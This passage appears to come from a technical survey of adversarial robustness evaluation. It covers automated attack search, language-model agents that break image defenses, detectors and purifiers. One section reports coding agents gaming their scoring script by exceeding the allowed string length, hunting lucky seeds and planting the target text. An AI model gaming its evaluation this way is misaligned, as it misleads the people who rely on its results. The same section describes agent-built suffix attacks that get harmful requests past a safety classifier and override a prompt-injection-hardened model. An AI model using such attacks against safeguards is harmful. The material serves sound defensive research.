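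The rule is a strong argument against relying on a fixed attack such as AutoAttack. It is a weaker argument against relying on a program that inspects the defense and adapts its attack. A designer could in principle build a defense to defeat that program, but could also build one to defeat a particular human expert. The practical question is how often such a program matches what experts find.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, started from the observation that people build adaptive attacks largely out of the same parts. They turned those parts into a search space and built a tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, to search it. Each attack in the space combines three kinds of choice:

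- A change to the network. The tool can delete any operation whose input and output have the same size. It can also apply BPDA to the operation, with the identity function, a single convolution or a small two-layer network as the substitute. The tool trains the last two to imitate the operation.
- An algorithm and its settings. There are eight algorithms, including PGD, Auto-PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, Square Attack and NES, a method that estimates gradients from the network's scores. The settings include the number of steps, restarts and averaging over random choices.
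- A loss. It can be targeted or untargeted, use logits or probabilities, and follow several formulas, including the logit-matching loss from the 2020 study.

The tool computes adversarial examples on the altered network but counts only those that also fool the real one. With the default settings, the search runs as follows.

1. Try every substitution and deletion with Auto-PGD, and keep the altered network that works best.
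2. Try 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images each. A statistical model uses the results so far to suggest the next combination.
3. Keep the best 16 and score them on 200 images, then keep the best four and score them on 400. The best of those is the first attack.
4. Set aside the images that this attack breaks, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest until there are three attacks.

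Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 defended CIFAR-10 networks. For a fair comparison, they added BPDA to AutoAttack when attacking networks with non-differentiable parts. The table shows robust accuracy for five of the 24.

| Network | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack, default | Adaptive AutoAttack, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading RobustBench network, 8/255 | 62.80% | 62.79% | not run |
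| Input transformations, 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% | not run |
| A RobustBench network with random rotation added, 8/255 | 49.53% | 41.99% | not run |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% | 17.70% |
| A network that rejects suspicious images, 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% | 26.87% |

On ten of the 24 networks, the new tool found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of images compared with AutoAttack. On the other 14 it did about as well and was typically twice as fast. The two largest gains needed longer searches. The 50.8% gain came from a sequence of eight attacks instead of three. For the k-Winners-Take-All network, Yao and colleagues raised the time limit for each attack from at most 3 seconds per image to 30, and the gain grew from 1.4 points to 47.2. They had made three of the ten networks themselves by adding a known defense to an existing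 network.

For the five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the two tools agreed to within 0.1 points, in line with the earlier checks on AutoAttack.

The tool came close to the hand-designed attacks and beat one of them. On the network that rejects suspicious images, the best attack by the network's designers had cut accuracy to 31.6%, and the longer search cut it to 26.87%. For the k-Winners-Take-All network, which the 2020 attack had cut to 0.16%, Yao and colleagues removed NES, the method behind that attack, from the search space, and the tool found another attack that cut accuracy to 2.31%. On the detector that counts attack steps, the tool cut accuracy to 3.07%, while the hand-designed attack had cut it to 0%. The tool had picked a rather weak version of PGD, which worked because its adversarial examples didn't make the network suspiciously confident.

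These results show that a program can do much of the trial and error that experts used to do by hand. But Yao and colleagues built the search space by studying attacks people had already designed, including those in the 2020 study. They accept that it is incomplete and that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack. The search also does not account for how long each attack takes to run, so one slow attack can use up the available time.

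### Language models as attackers

A language model can read a defense's code and write new code to attack it, so it isn't limited to a list of parts. In 2023, Carlini published a break of AI-Guardian, another defense against adversarial examples, that he carried out with a language model's help. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could carry out the whole attack themselves.

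Their benchmark has 75 implementations of defenses. Of these, 51 are research code from published papers, and 24 come from a self-study course whose creators rewrote known defenses to make them easy to analyze. The model receives the defense's code, a working version of its forward pass, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the budget. An attack counts as successful if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy.

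The agent is a language model that can run code, read and write files, and check whether it has finished a stage. It works through four stages:

1. Write a forward pass that takes an image and returns a probability for each label.
2. Make that forward pass differentiable, for instance by replacing a rounding step.
3. Run the fast gradient sign method once, to check that the gradient points towards adversarial examples.
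4. Extend the single step into a multi-step attack such as PGD.

The table shows how many of the 51 research defenses each model got through at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Single step | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Multi-step attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

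Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 research defenses, or 21%, and 13 of the 24 teaching versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the teaching versions (18, or 75%) but only 6 of the research defenses, though a chart caption gives 9. Between them, the models broke 14 research defenses. These models were available in March 2025, and later ones may do better.

Most failures came before the attack itself. The models often couldn't convert complicated image processing into a form the network library could use. With randomized defenses, they sometimes had a correct forward pass but discarded it because its outputs didn't match the original exactly. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of the machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. One model got past the second stage by writing a gradient function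 that returned the sum of the pixels, which didn't give the attack a useful direction.

Giving the model the paper that described the defense did not improve its results and sometimes made them worse. Giving it a published attack on the same defense made no significant difference. Reasoning models generally did worse, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse when o3-mini advised it after every five actions. Carlini and colleagues suggest that reasoning models need a differently designed agent.

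Some of the benchmark's defenses work, so even a perfect attacker would score below 100% under its pass mark. For example, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The second figure is slightly more than half the first, so an attack as strong as AutoAttack would still count as a failure. The best agent's 21% therefore understates how close it came to the highest possible score.

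An agent's failure to break a defense is weak evidence that the defense is robust. The benchmark includes three versions of Sabre. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of one from 99.8% to 3.1% and of another from 87.9% to 18.6%. The third stayed above 99% against every model that produced a working attack, although Carlini had broken each version he tested by changing at most one line.

### Agents that write new attack algorithms

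In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote general attack algorithms instead of attacks on a single defense. The attacks are white-box attacks on language models. The attacker adds a short string of tokens x (words or pieces of words) to the model's input, and changes the tokens until the model produces a chosen target text t. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\left(t_i \mid \text{input}, x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}\right)$$

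which is low when the model is likely to produce the target one token after another. Tokens are discrete, so PGD can't be applied directly. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries them and keeps the one that lowers the loss most.

The researchers gave a coding agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, code and results for 33 existing attack methods, along with a script that scored a new method under a fixed computing budget. The agent then repeated a cycle:

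1. Read the results and code so far.
2. Propose a new variant and write it as a program.
3. Run it on a graphics processor.
4. Use the score to choose the next variant.

The first experiment targeted an OpenAI safeguard model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best existing method got 47.5% of these past the filter, while the agent's best methods from two independent runs got 75% and 80% past it. The existing method had a loss of 0.02 on the development request but 0.91 on the others. The agent's best method had a loss of 0.13 on the development request and 0.23 on the others, so it carried over to new requests much better.

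The second experiment used random ten-token target texts so that the agents could not exploit the target's meaning. For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 of the existing methods with Optuna, a standard program for choosing settings, with 100 trials each. The table shows average loss on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Method | Loss on development targets | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
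| Best existing method, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| Best existing method, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |

Claude Opus 4.6 beat the tuned methods within six attempts. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms, without further development, against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text. The attacker had to make the model output the word "Hacked" on 50 test instructions. The best methods from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned existing method. On the smaller 8B version, they succeeded 84% and 92% of the time.

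The agents depended heavily on the existing methods. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only GCG to start from, its best loss on the development targets rose from 0.12 to 2.12, worse than Optuna's 1.70. GPT-5.5's best loss rose from 1.06 to 6.03. The agents still had internet access, and Claude Opus 4.6 used it to find another published method.

Most of the progress came from combining existing methods and adjusting their settings. One combination had 46 variants that differed only in settings, and the best of them was the strongest method of the run. The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape when the search got stuck, such as replacing random tokens after a long stretch without improvement. The researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm. They suspect that their setup is part of the reason, because an agent could learn only from complete attack runs and had little chance to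 examine intermediate steps.

Some agents also exploited the scoring. Late in one run, Claude Opus 4.6 lengthened the added string beyond the allowed limit, searched for lucky random seeds and started each attempt from the previous best answer. These tricks lowered the loss on the development request but did not work on the held-out requests. GPT-5.5 found that it could put the target text into the starting string, which gave a very low loss (0.04) even on new random targets. Against Meta-SecAlign, that method did worse than the tuned existing methods. Testing on new targets of the same kind was therefore enough to expose Claude's tricks, but exposing GPT-5.5's required a different task.

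The researchers argue that every new defense should have to withstand automated search as a minimum. The search found much stronger attacks than ordinary tuning did, so a robustness claim made without it would be hard to believe. But the researchers chose the loss, the target text and the length of the added string, and the agents worked mainly on the optimization. In the 2020 study, the hardest part was often finding the component that stopped an attack or noticing that the loss didn't match the attacker's goal. A better optimizer wouldn't have fixed the loss in the cat-and-dog example, because raising every detector's score would still have counted as progress.

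## Detectors of adversarial examples

A detector lets a defense refuse an input instead of labelling it. To get past such a defense, an attacker must find an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Researchers turned to detection around 2017, after most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed. Many assumed that detecting an adversarial example would be easier than classifying it correctly.

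### Scoring a detector

A detector that rejects every image never lets an attack through, so the score has to include clean images. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts a defense as robust on an image only if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts the clean image and labels it correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the perturbation budget.

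Most detectors compute a suspicion score and reject images above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images (false positives). Papers often summarize this trade-off with the AUC, the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean image (50% is chance). The AUC takes every threshold into account, including ones that reject half of all clean images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) recommend instead reporting the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. False positives matter because attacks are usually rare. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate rejects about 50 clean images for every attack it receives.

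When a paper gives a detector's error rates at one threshold, Tramèr subtracts their sum from 100% to get a lower bound on robust accuracy with detection. One CIFAR-10 detector rejected up to 20% of clean images and missed up to 19% of attacks, and its classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images, so its robust accuracy with detection is at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. The true figure may be higher because the sum counts an image twice if it causes two kinds of error.

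### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, which fall into four groups.

- **A second network (three detectors).** One scheme retrains the classifier with "adversarial" as an additional label. Another trains a separate yes-or-no network on images, and another trains such a network on the classifier's inner layers.
- **Principal component analysis (three).** This method describes an image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The schemes look for unusual weights, either in the image or in the inner layers, or discard the minor patterns altogether.
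- **Statistical tests (two).** One compares a whole batch of images with a clean batch. The other, kernel density estimation, measures how close an image's features are to those of training images with the same label.
- **Randomizing or blurring (two).** One switches off random neurons (dropout) and rejects an image if the answers vary. The other blurs the image before classifying it.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker knows the classifier but not that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker also knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but not its weights or exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about both the classifier and the detector.

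Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their papers suggested, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used their own strong attack and many of the designers had used weak ones. The detector network on the inner layers caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of clean images. The batch test couldn't distinguish 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from clean ones.

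One detector worked on handwritten digits for a reason unrelated to adversarial examples. The digits are centered, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the minor patterns the detector examines consist mostly of those pixels. Typical attacks change the border slightly, which gives these patterns unusually large weights. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the difference between normal and adversarial images disappeared.

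The perfect-knowledge attacker broke all ten. The table shows the average l2 change needed to force a chosen label on a digit.

| Detector | Average l2 change |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Blurring | 2.05 |
| Additional "adversarial" label | 2.26 |
| Separate network on images | 2.31 |
| Dropout | 3.68 |
| Kernel density estimation | 3.81 |

Changes of nearly 4 start to become visible on digits. On CIFAR-10, however, kernel density estimation was useless because the closest adversarial example was rated more typical than the original image 80% of the time. Dropout worked best on CIFAR-10, raising the necessary change about fivefold to 1.1. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only detector they had not completely broken, although a change of 1.1 is still invisible (about 5 levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the image).

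Keeping the detector's weights secret made little difference. The limited-knowledge attacker trained a copy of the defense on different images and attacked that. Against the additional-label defense, 98% of the examples transferred. Their average change was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for transferring between undefended networks. Against dropout, 90% transferred, rising to 98% when the attacker made the changes 15% larger.

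### Turning a detector into an extra label

To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one network with an extra output. Suppose the classifier has N labels and logits Z_F, and the detector's score Z_D is positive for images it rejects. The combined network G keeps those N logits unchanged and adds one more output:

$$G_{N+1}(x) = \bigl(1 + Z_D(x)\bigr)\,\max_{j \le N} Z_{F,j}(x) .$$

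If the logits are 10 for "cat" and 6 for "dog" and the detector's score is 0.5, the extra output is (0.5 + 1) × 10 = 15. This is the highest output, so G classifies the input as "adversarial". If the detector's score is −0.2, the extra output is 8 and G classifies the input as "cat". (The construction assumes that the largest logit is positive.) The attacker can now run an ordinary attack on G with "dog" as the target. To succeed, the attack must make the "dog" logit the largest and also push the detector's score below zero, because the extra output is a multiple of the largest logit and rises with it. The attack succeeded on every digit against the separate network.

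The same construction failed against the dropout detector, which still caught 60% of the examples. The detector's uncertainty score depends on probabilities, and as with other probability-based losses, the Carlini–Wagner attack couldn't find a workable constant c. Carlini and Wagner instead chose several random sets of neurons to switch off and summed the margin losses of the resulting networks. If all of these networks mislabel an image the same way, the detector measures little disagreement. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

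### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A detector can also fail against an attacker who makes no attempt to evade it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a measure of how an image's neighbours are spread around it. They took the distances r₁ to r_k from the image to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images, using the activations of a network layer in place of pixels, and computed

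$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)} .$$

Ma and colleagues proposed detecting adversarial examples by their local intrinsic dimensionality, a score estimated from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours. The score is higher when those distances are nearly equal. Four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give 1.7, while four at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 5.8. Nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away in a space with many dimensions, because most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Ma and colleagues reasoned that ordinary images lie close to a surface with few dimensions, while an adversarial change can go in any direction. The change therefore moves the image off that surface, which should raise its score.

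"Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" describes a simple classifier trained on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) scores from all layers of a network, and reports an AUC of 98.94% on CIFAR-10 against the Carlini–Wagner attack. LID was one of the nine defenses studied in "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018), although its creators had not meant it as a defense. They did test an adaptive attack with an added penalty for high LID scores, which found no valid adversarial example for any image.

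Athalye and colleagues took that result as a sign that the attack was stuck, because it had failed even with no limit on the size of its changes. The gradient describes the distances to the image's current neighbours, but the neighbours change as the image moves. The team instead attacked only the classifier and raised the attack's confidence, so that the wrong label won by a wide margin. With changes limited to 0.015 in the l∞ norm, this cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images, compared with 98% of clean ones.

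Ma and colleagues trained the detector on low-confidence examples, which lie just across the border between two labels. High-confidence examples probably lie deeper among the images of the wrong label, where the neighbours look more normal. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested whether better training data would fix this. When they trained and tested the detector on the same attack at the same confidence κ, its detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% at κ = 0 to 43% at κ = 20. Training on a mixture of confidence levels made it worse, with a detection rate of 45% even at κ = 0. Lu, Chen and Yu don't give the false-positive rate, but the AUC also fell from 99% at κ = 0 to 83% at κ = 20, so a badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation.

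### Balancing two losses

Many detectors have survived their designers' own adaptive attacks because those attacks minimized the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score. If λ is too small, the detector catches the misclassified image, and if λ is too large, the image passes the detector but keeps its correct label. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this "perturbation waste", because the attack uses up its perturbation budget on a condition it has already met. The best λ may also change during a single search. Carlini and Wagner had avoided this problem for kernel density estimation with a two-stage attack. They first found an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until the detector accepted it, using a different constant for each stage.

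Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two more general methods. Selective gradient descent checks the label before each step. If the image doesn't yet have the target label t, the step lowers the classifier's loss L, and otherwise it lowers the detector's score g. But the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step undoes the one before. Orthogonal gradient descent therefore removes from each gradient the part that lies along the other:

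$$u = \begin{cases} \nabla L - \dfrac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g & \text{if } f(x) \ne t \\[2ex] \nabla g - \dfrac{\nabla g \cdot \nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|^2}\,\nabla L & \text{if } f(x) = t . \end{cases}$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient of the classifier's loss L is (2, 1), and the gradient of the detector's score g is (−1, 0). A small step against (2, 1) lowers the loss but raises the detector's score. Removing the part of (2, 1) along (−1, 0) leaves (0, 1), and a small step against that still lowers the loss without changing the detector's score. In the usual notation, the projection formula in their paper swaps the two gradients, which doesn't match their description.

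The table gives the success rates of attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The attacks used a random target label for each image and an l∞ budget of 0.01, and each detector's threshold was set to reject 5% of clean images.

| Detector | Designers' attack | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (planted weaknesses that attract attacks) | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis (a network reading inner layers) | up to 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
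| Sensitivity inconsistency (compares two classifiers) | up to 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis (statistics of neighbouring pixels) | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

At a budget of 0.031, every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded 100% or nearly 100% of the time. For the steganalysis detector, they replaced the original set of classifiers with a small neural network, so the result is weaker evidence about the published system. The second row shows why an evaluator should try both methods. They warn against applying the orthogonal version blindly to future detectors.

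*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) uses an attack to find images that fool the detector, then trains the detector to catch them. Adversarial training has done better than other methods for classifiers, so it is reasonable to try it on detectors, but a theorem suggests that the gain will be limited.

### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε could build a classifier robust at distance ε/2. Here a detector is a classifier that can reject inputs. It is robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within ε of x. Suppose the detector is robust on x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. The new classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that image. The search always succeeds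 because x itself is within range, and the label is correct because any image the search finds is within ε of x. The search is not computationally efficient, so the proof does not provide a practical defense.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Output the label of whichever image the search finds.

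If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search can't come back empty, because the clean image x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image x′, but the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon .$$

The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x, so it also labels x′ correctly. The classifier is therefore robust on every image on which the detector is robust. The same result holds in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

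The converse also holds. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. If an image within ε of x passes this test, the point halfway to x must share its label. That point is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly, and the image's label is correct too. The detector's accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

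A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would therefore give a classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best known classifier without extra data had about 79%. The classifier would be far too slow to use, because step 2 has to search exhaustively through a neural network's inputs. The argument depends on whether unlimited computing time could produce a much more robust classifier. Tramèr thinks it probably couldn't, because current classifiers seem to lack data more than computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images but falls short on new ones, and the RobustBench record has risen mainly with more training images. But this is evidence about training, and nobody has shown that a long search at test time can't help.

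### What published detectors had claimed

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any known. The table shows some of the comparisons.

| Dataset and detector's budget | Detector's implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, l2 4.2 (local intrinsic dimensionality) | at least 99% | 72% |
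| CIFAR-10, l2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The detector in the third row also had a claimed result of at least 74% on digits at an l2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit with a different label, so an attacker could often swap one digit for another.

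Some of these claims are partly Tramèr's interpretation. Most of the papers had tested only static attacks, and he treated their detection rates as estimates of the worst case. Ma and colleagues, for example, had said that their measure wasn't meant as a pure defense. For papers that did present a defense, his interpretation is fair, because a detection rate against a few fixed attacks matters for security only if it carries over to other attacks.

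A detector can pass the check and still not work, because a modest claim can be plausible and false. The detector in the last row, for example, measures how logits respond to random noise, and in the 2020 study of thirteen defenses it missed every adversarial example made to attack it.

Certified defenses allow a fairer comparison of detectors and classifiers because their robust accuracy is proven and so can't be inflated. The best certified classifier Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At 8/255 and 16/255, respectively, the figures were 33% and 32%. Rejecting inputs thus seems to give a real but limited advantage, roughly doubling the budget a defense can withstand with similar accuracy.

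The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, which doesn't obey this inequality, so the theorem doesn't cover patch detectors. The theorem treats each image separately, so it doesn't cover detectors that check a sequence of queries for signs of an attack. It also doesn't cover filters on the inputs and outputs of language models, where usually no distance limits what the attacker may write.

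## Input transformation and purification

A purifier tries to remove the perturbation from an input and then classifies the result, whereas a detector refuses suspicious inputs. Purification is attractive because designers can add it in front of an existing classifier without retraining. Early purifiers compressed or smoothed the image, and recent ones run an image generator for up to hundreds of steps. Many purifiers did well in tests until someone found a usable gradient through the cleaning step.

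### Five transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five ways of cleaning ImageNet photographs:

- Cropping and rescaling cuts 30 random 90 × 90 squares from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each one and averages the predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of eight levels.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail.
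- Total variance minimization drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs a smooth image from the rest.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches of clean photographs, which it picks from a database of a million.

For total variance minimization, let X be 1 for the pixels the defense keeps and 0 for the others. The defense then solves

$$\min_z \; \|X \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

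where TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The first term keeps the new image z close to the input x, and the second penalizes the fine speckle that adversarial changes tend to add. (The formula in the paper has 1 − X in place of X, which would fit z to the dropped pixels.)

Guo and colleagues measured the size of an adversarial perturbation as its l2 norm divided by the image's l2 norm. At 6%, accuracy under four attacks was 41% to 50% with cropping, 31% to 48% with total variance minimization and 31% to 40% with quilting. Without an attack, accuracy with the three defenses was between 65% and 70%. The attacker had the network's weights but didn't know that the images were transformed before classification.

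Guo and colleagues expected the two more elaborate transformations to also resist an informed attacker. Quilting chooses patches from a list, a step that has no derivative. Both methods also make random choices, so an attacker's change to an image must work for every version the defense might produce. They concluded that a strong transformation should be non-differentiable and random, but they did not test this conclusion, leaving attacks designed around their transformations to future work.

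Athalye and colleagues ran that test as part of their study of nine defenses. They averaged the gradient over many random crops to attack cropping, used BPDA with the identity function for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and combined both techniques for the last two transformations. The strongest defenses had kept over 60% accuracy when attacks changed images by 1%, the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered, but the new attack reduced accuracy to 0% at that budget. The identity works even for quilting, because brightening a region of the input tends to make the defense select brighter patches. Athalye and colleagues add that quilting may be more robust against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

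### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, replaced the fixed transformation with a generative model of what images normally look like. They found that adversarial examples had much lower probability under such a model than clean images did, and proposed moving each input to a more probable image nearby. Their model, PixelCNN, predicts each colour value from the values before it. The defense works through the image in the same order:

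1. Take the next colour value, say 120, and allow anything within 16 levels of it (104 to 136).
2. Ask the model how likely each value is, given the pixels already cleaned.
3. Write in the most likely allowed value and move on.

On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 46% under the strongest attack tried at 8/255. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system by differentiating through every cleaning step. The gradients vanished, and after about ten hours of computing the attack returned 100 images identical to the originals. They took this as evidence that such adversarial examples are hard to find, but the attack never changed the images, so it had not searched for any. They also published their code and invited others to attack the defense.

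To attack PixelDefend, Athalye and colleagues again treated the purification step as the identity function when computing gradients, which let them skip the long chain of derivatives. Accuracy fell to 9%. They used a newer version of the generative model, so they didn't attack exactly the same system. PixelDefend added no robustness when they put it in front of an adversarially trained network.

### Defense-GAN and reparameterization

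Defense-GAN uses a generator G, which turns a short list of random numbers z into an image of a handwritten digit. To classify an input x, the defense uses gradient descent from several random starting points to search for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. *Defense-GAN* (2018) acknowledges that the defense depends on the quality of the generator and on search settings that are hard to choose without knowing the attack.

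The defense was tested with an attack that differentiates through the whole search. Even with no limit on how much it could change the input, the attack fooled the weakest version of the defense only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

Reparameterization avoids the search. If the defense always found the closest image the generator can make, it would return any generated image unchanged. An attacker can therefore look for an adversarial example among generated images only:

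$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the image close to x, and the loss ℓ is low when the classifier misclassifies it. The attacker optimizes z, so the gradient passes through the generator once and never through the search. Athalye and colleagues started from the z that best matches x and ran 50,000 steps per image, which took under a minute. The attack always succeeded against an ideal version of the defense, but it needed an average l2 change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended network.

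The same images did not defeat the real Defense-GAN because its search is inexact and often settles on a different generated image from the one the attacker supplied. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time with l2 changes of up to about 4. The remaining 55% accuracy is therefore due in good part to errors in the search, and improving the search would make the defense easier to attack by reparameterization. They tested the attack only on digits because the generator wasn't accurate enough for CIFAR-10.

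### DiffPure

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise a little at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model as a purifier. DiffPure has four steps.

1. Choose a noise level t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise). For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they chose 0.1.
2. Shrink the input x_a slightly and add random Gaussian noise n:

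$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; n$$

3. Run the model in reverse from t* to 0. In each small time step Δt, it updates the image by

$$x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta \left(x + 2 s_\theta(x,t)\right)\Delta t + \sqrt{\beta \Delta t}\; n'$$

Here β is the noise rate at that moment and n′ is fresh noise. The network's output s_θ points towards more probable images.

4. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

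With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.9 at t* = 0.1. Step 2 then multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 on the −1 to 1 scale that diffusion models normally use. On the 0 to 255 scale, that is about 41, or five times the attacker's budget of 8. The noise swamps the perturbation, and the model then fills in the lost detail.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial images closer to the distribution of clean ones. They also bounded the distance between the cleaned image and the original, and part of this bound grows with the noise level. The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation without erasing the object. The first theorem guarantees only that the distributions get closer, so it doesn't rule out perturbations chosen to survive the cleaning.

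On 512 test images, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy against AutoAttack, which averaged its gradients over 20 random draws. The best network of the same design that was adversarially trained without extra data kept 65.24%. When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from step 3, accuracy under attack fell to 39.86%, and they suggested that randomness makes the defense stronger. The randomness could also have weakened the attack by making its gradients less reliable.

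### Computing a gradient through the purifier

*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the poor results of earlier automated attacks against diffusion purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. Memory is the most immediate problem because computing an exact gradient normally requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes a 2 GB diffusion model that needs up to 25 GB to track five steps. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim could fit no more than 20 steps for small CIFAR-10 images into 40 GB.

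Evaluators have found several ways around the memory limit, each with a different cost.

- BPDA needs no gradient from the purifier, but a good substitute is hard to find.
- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, solves a second equation for the gradient while running the denoising backwards. It stores almost nothing, but the gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors stay small.
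- The surrogate process of Lee and Kim removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and differentiates through those. The gradient is exact for the shortened purifier and approximate for the real one.
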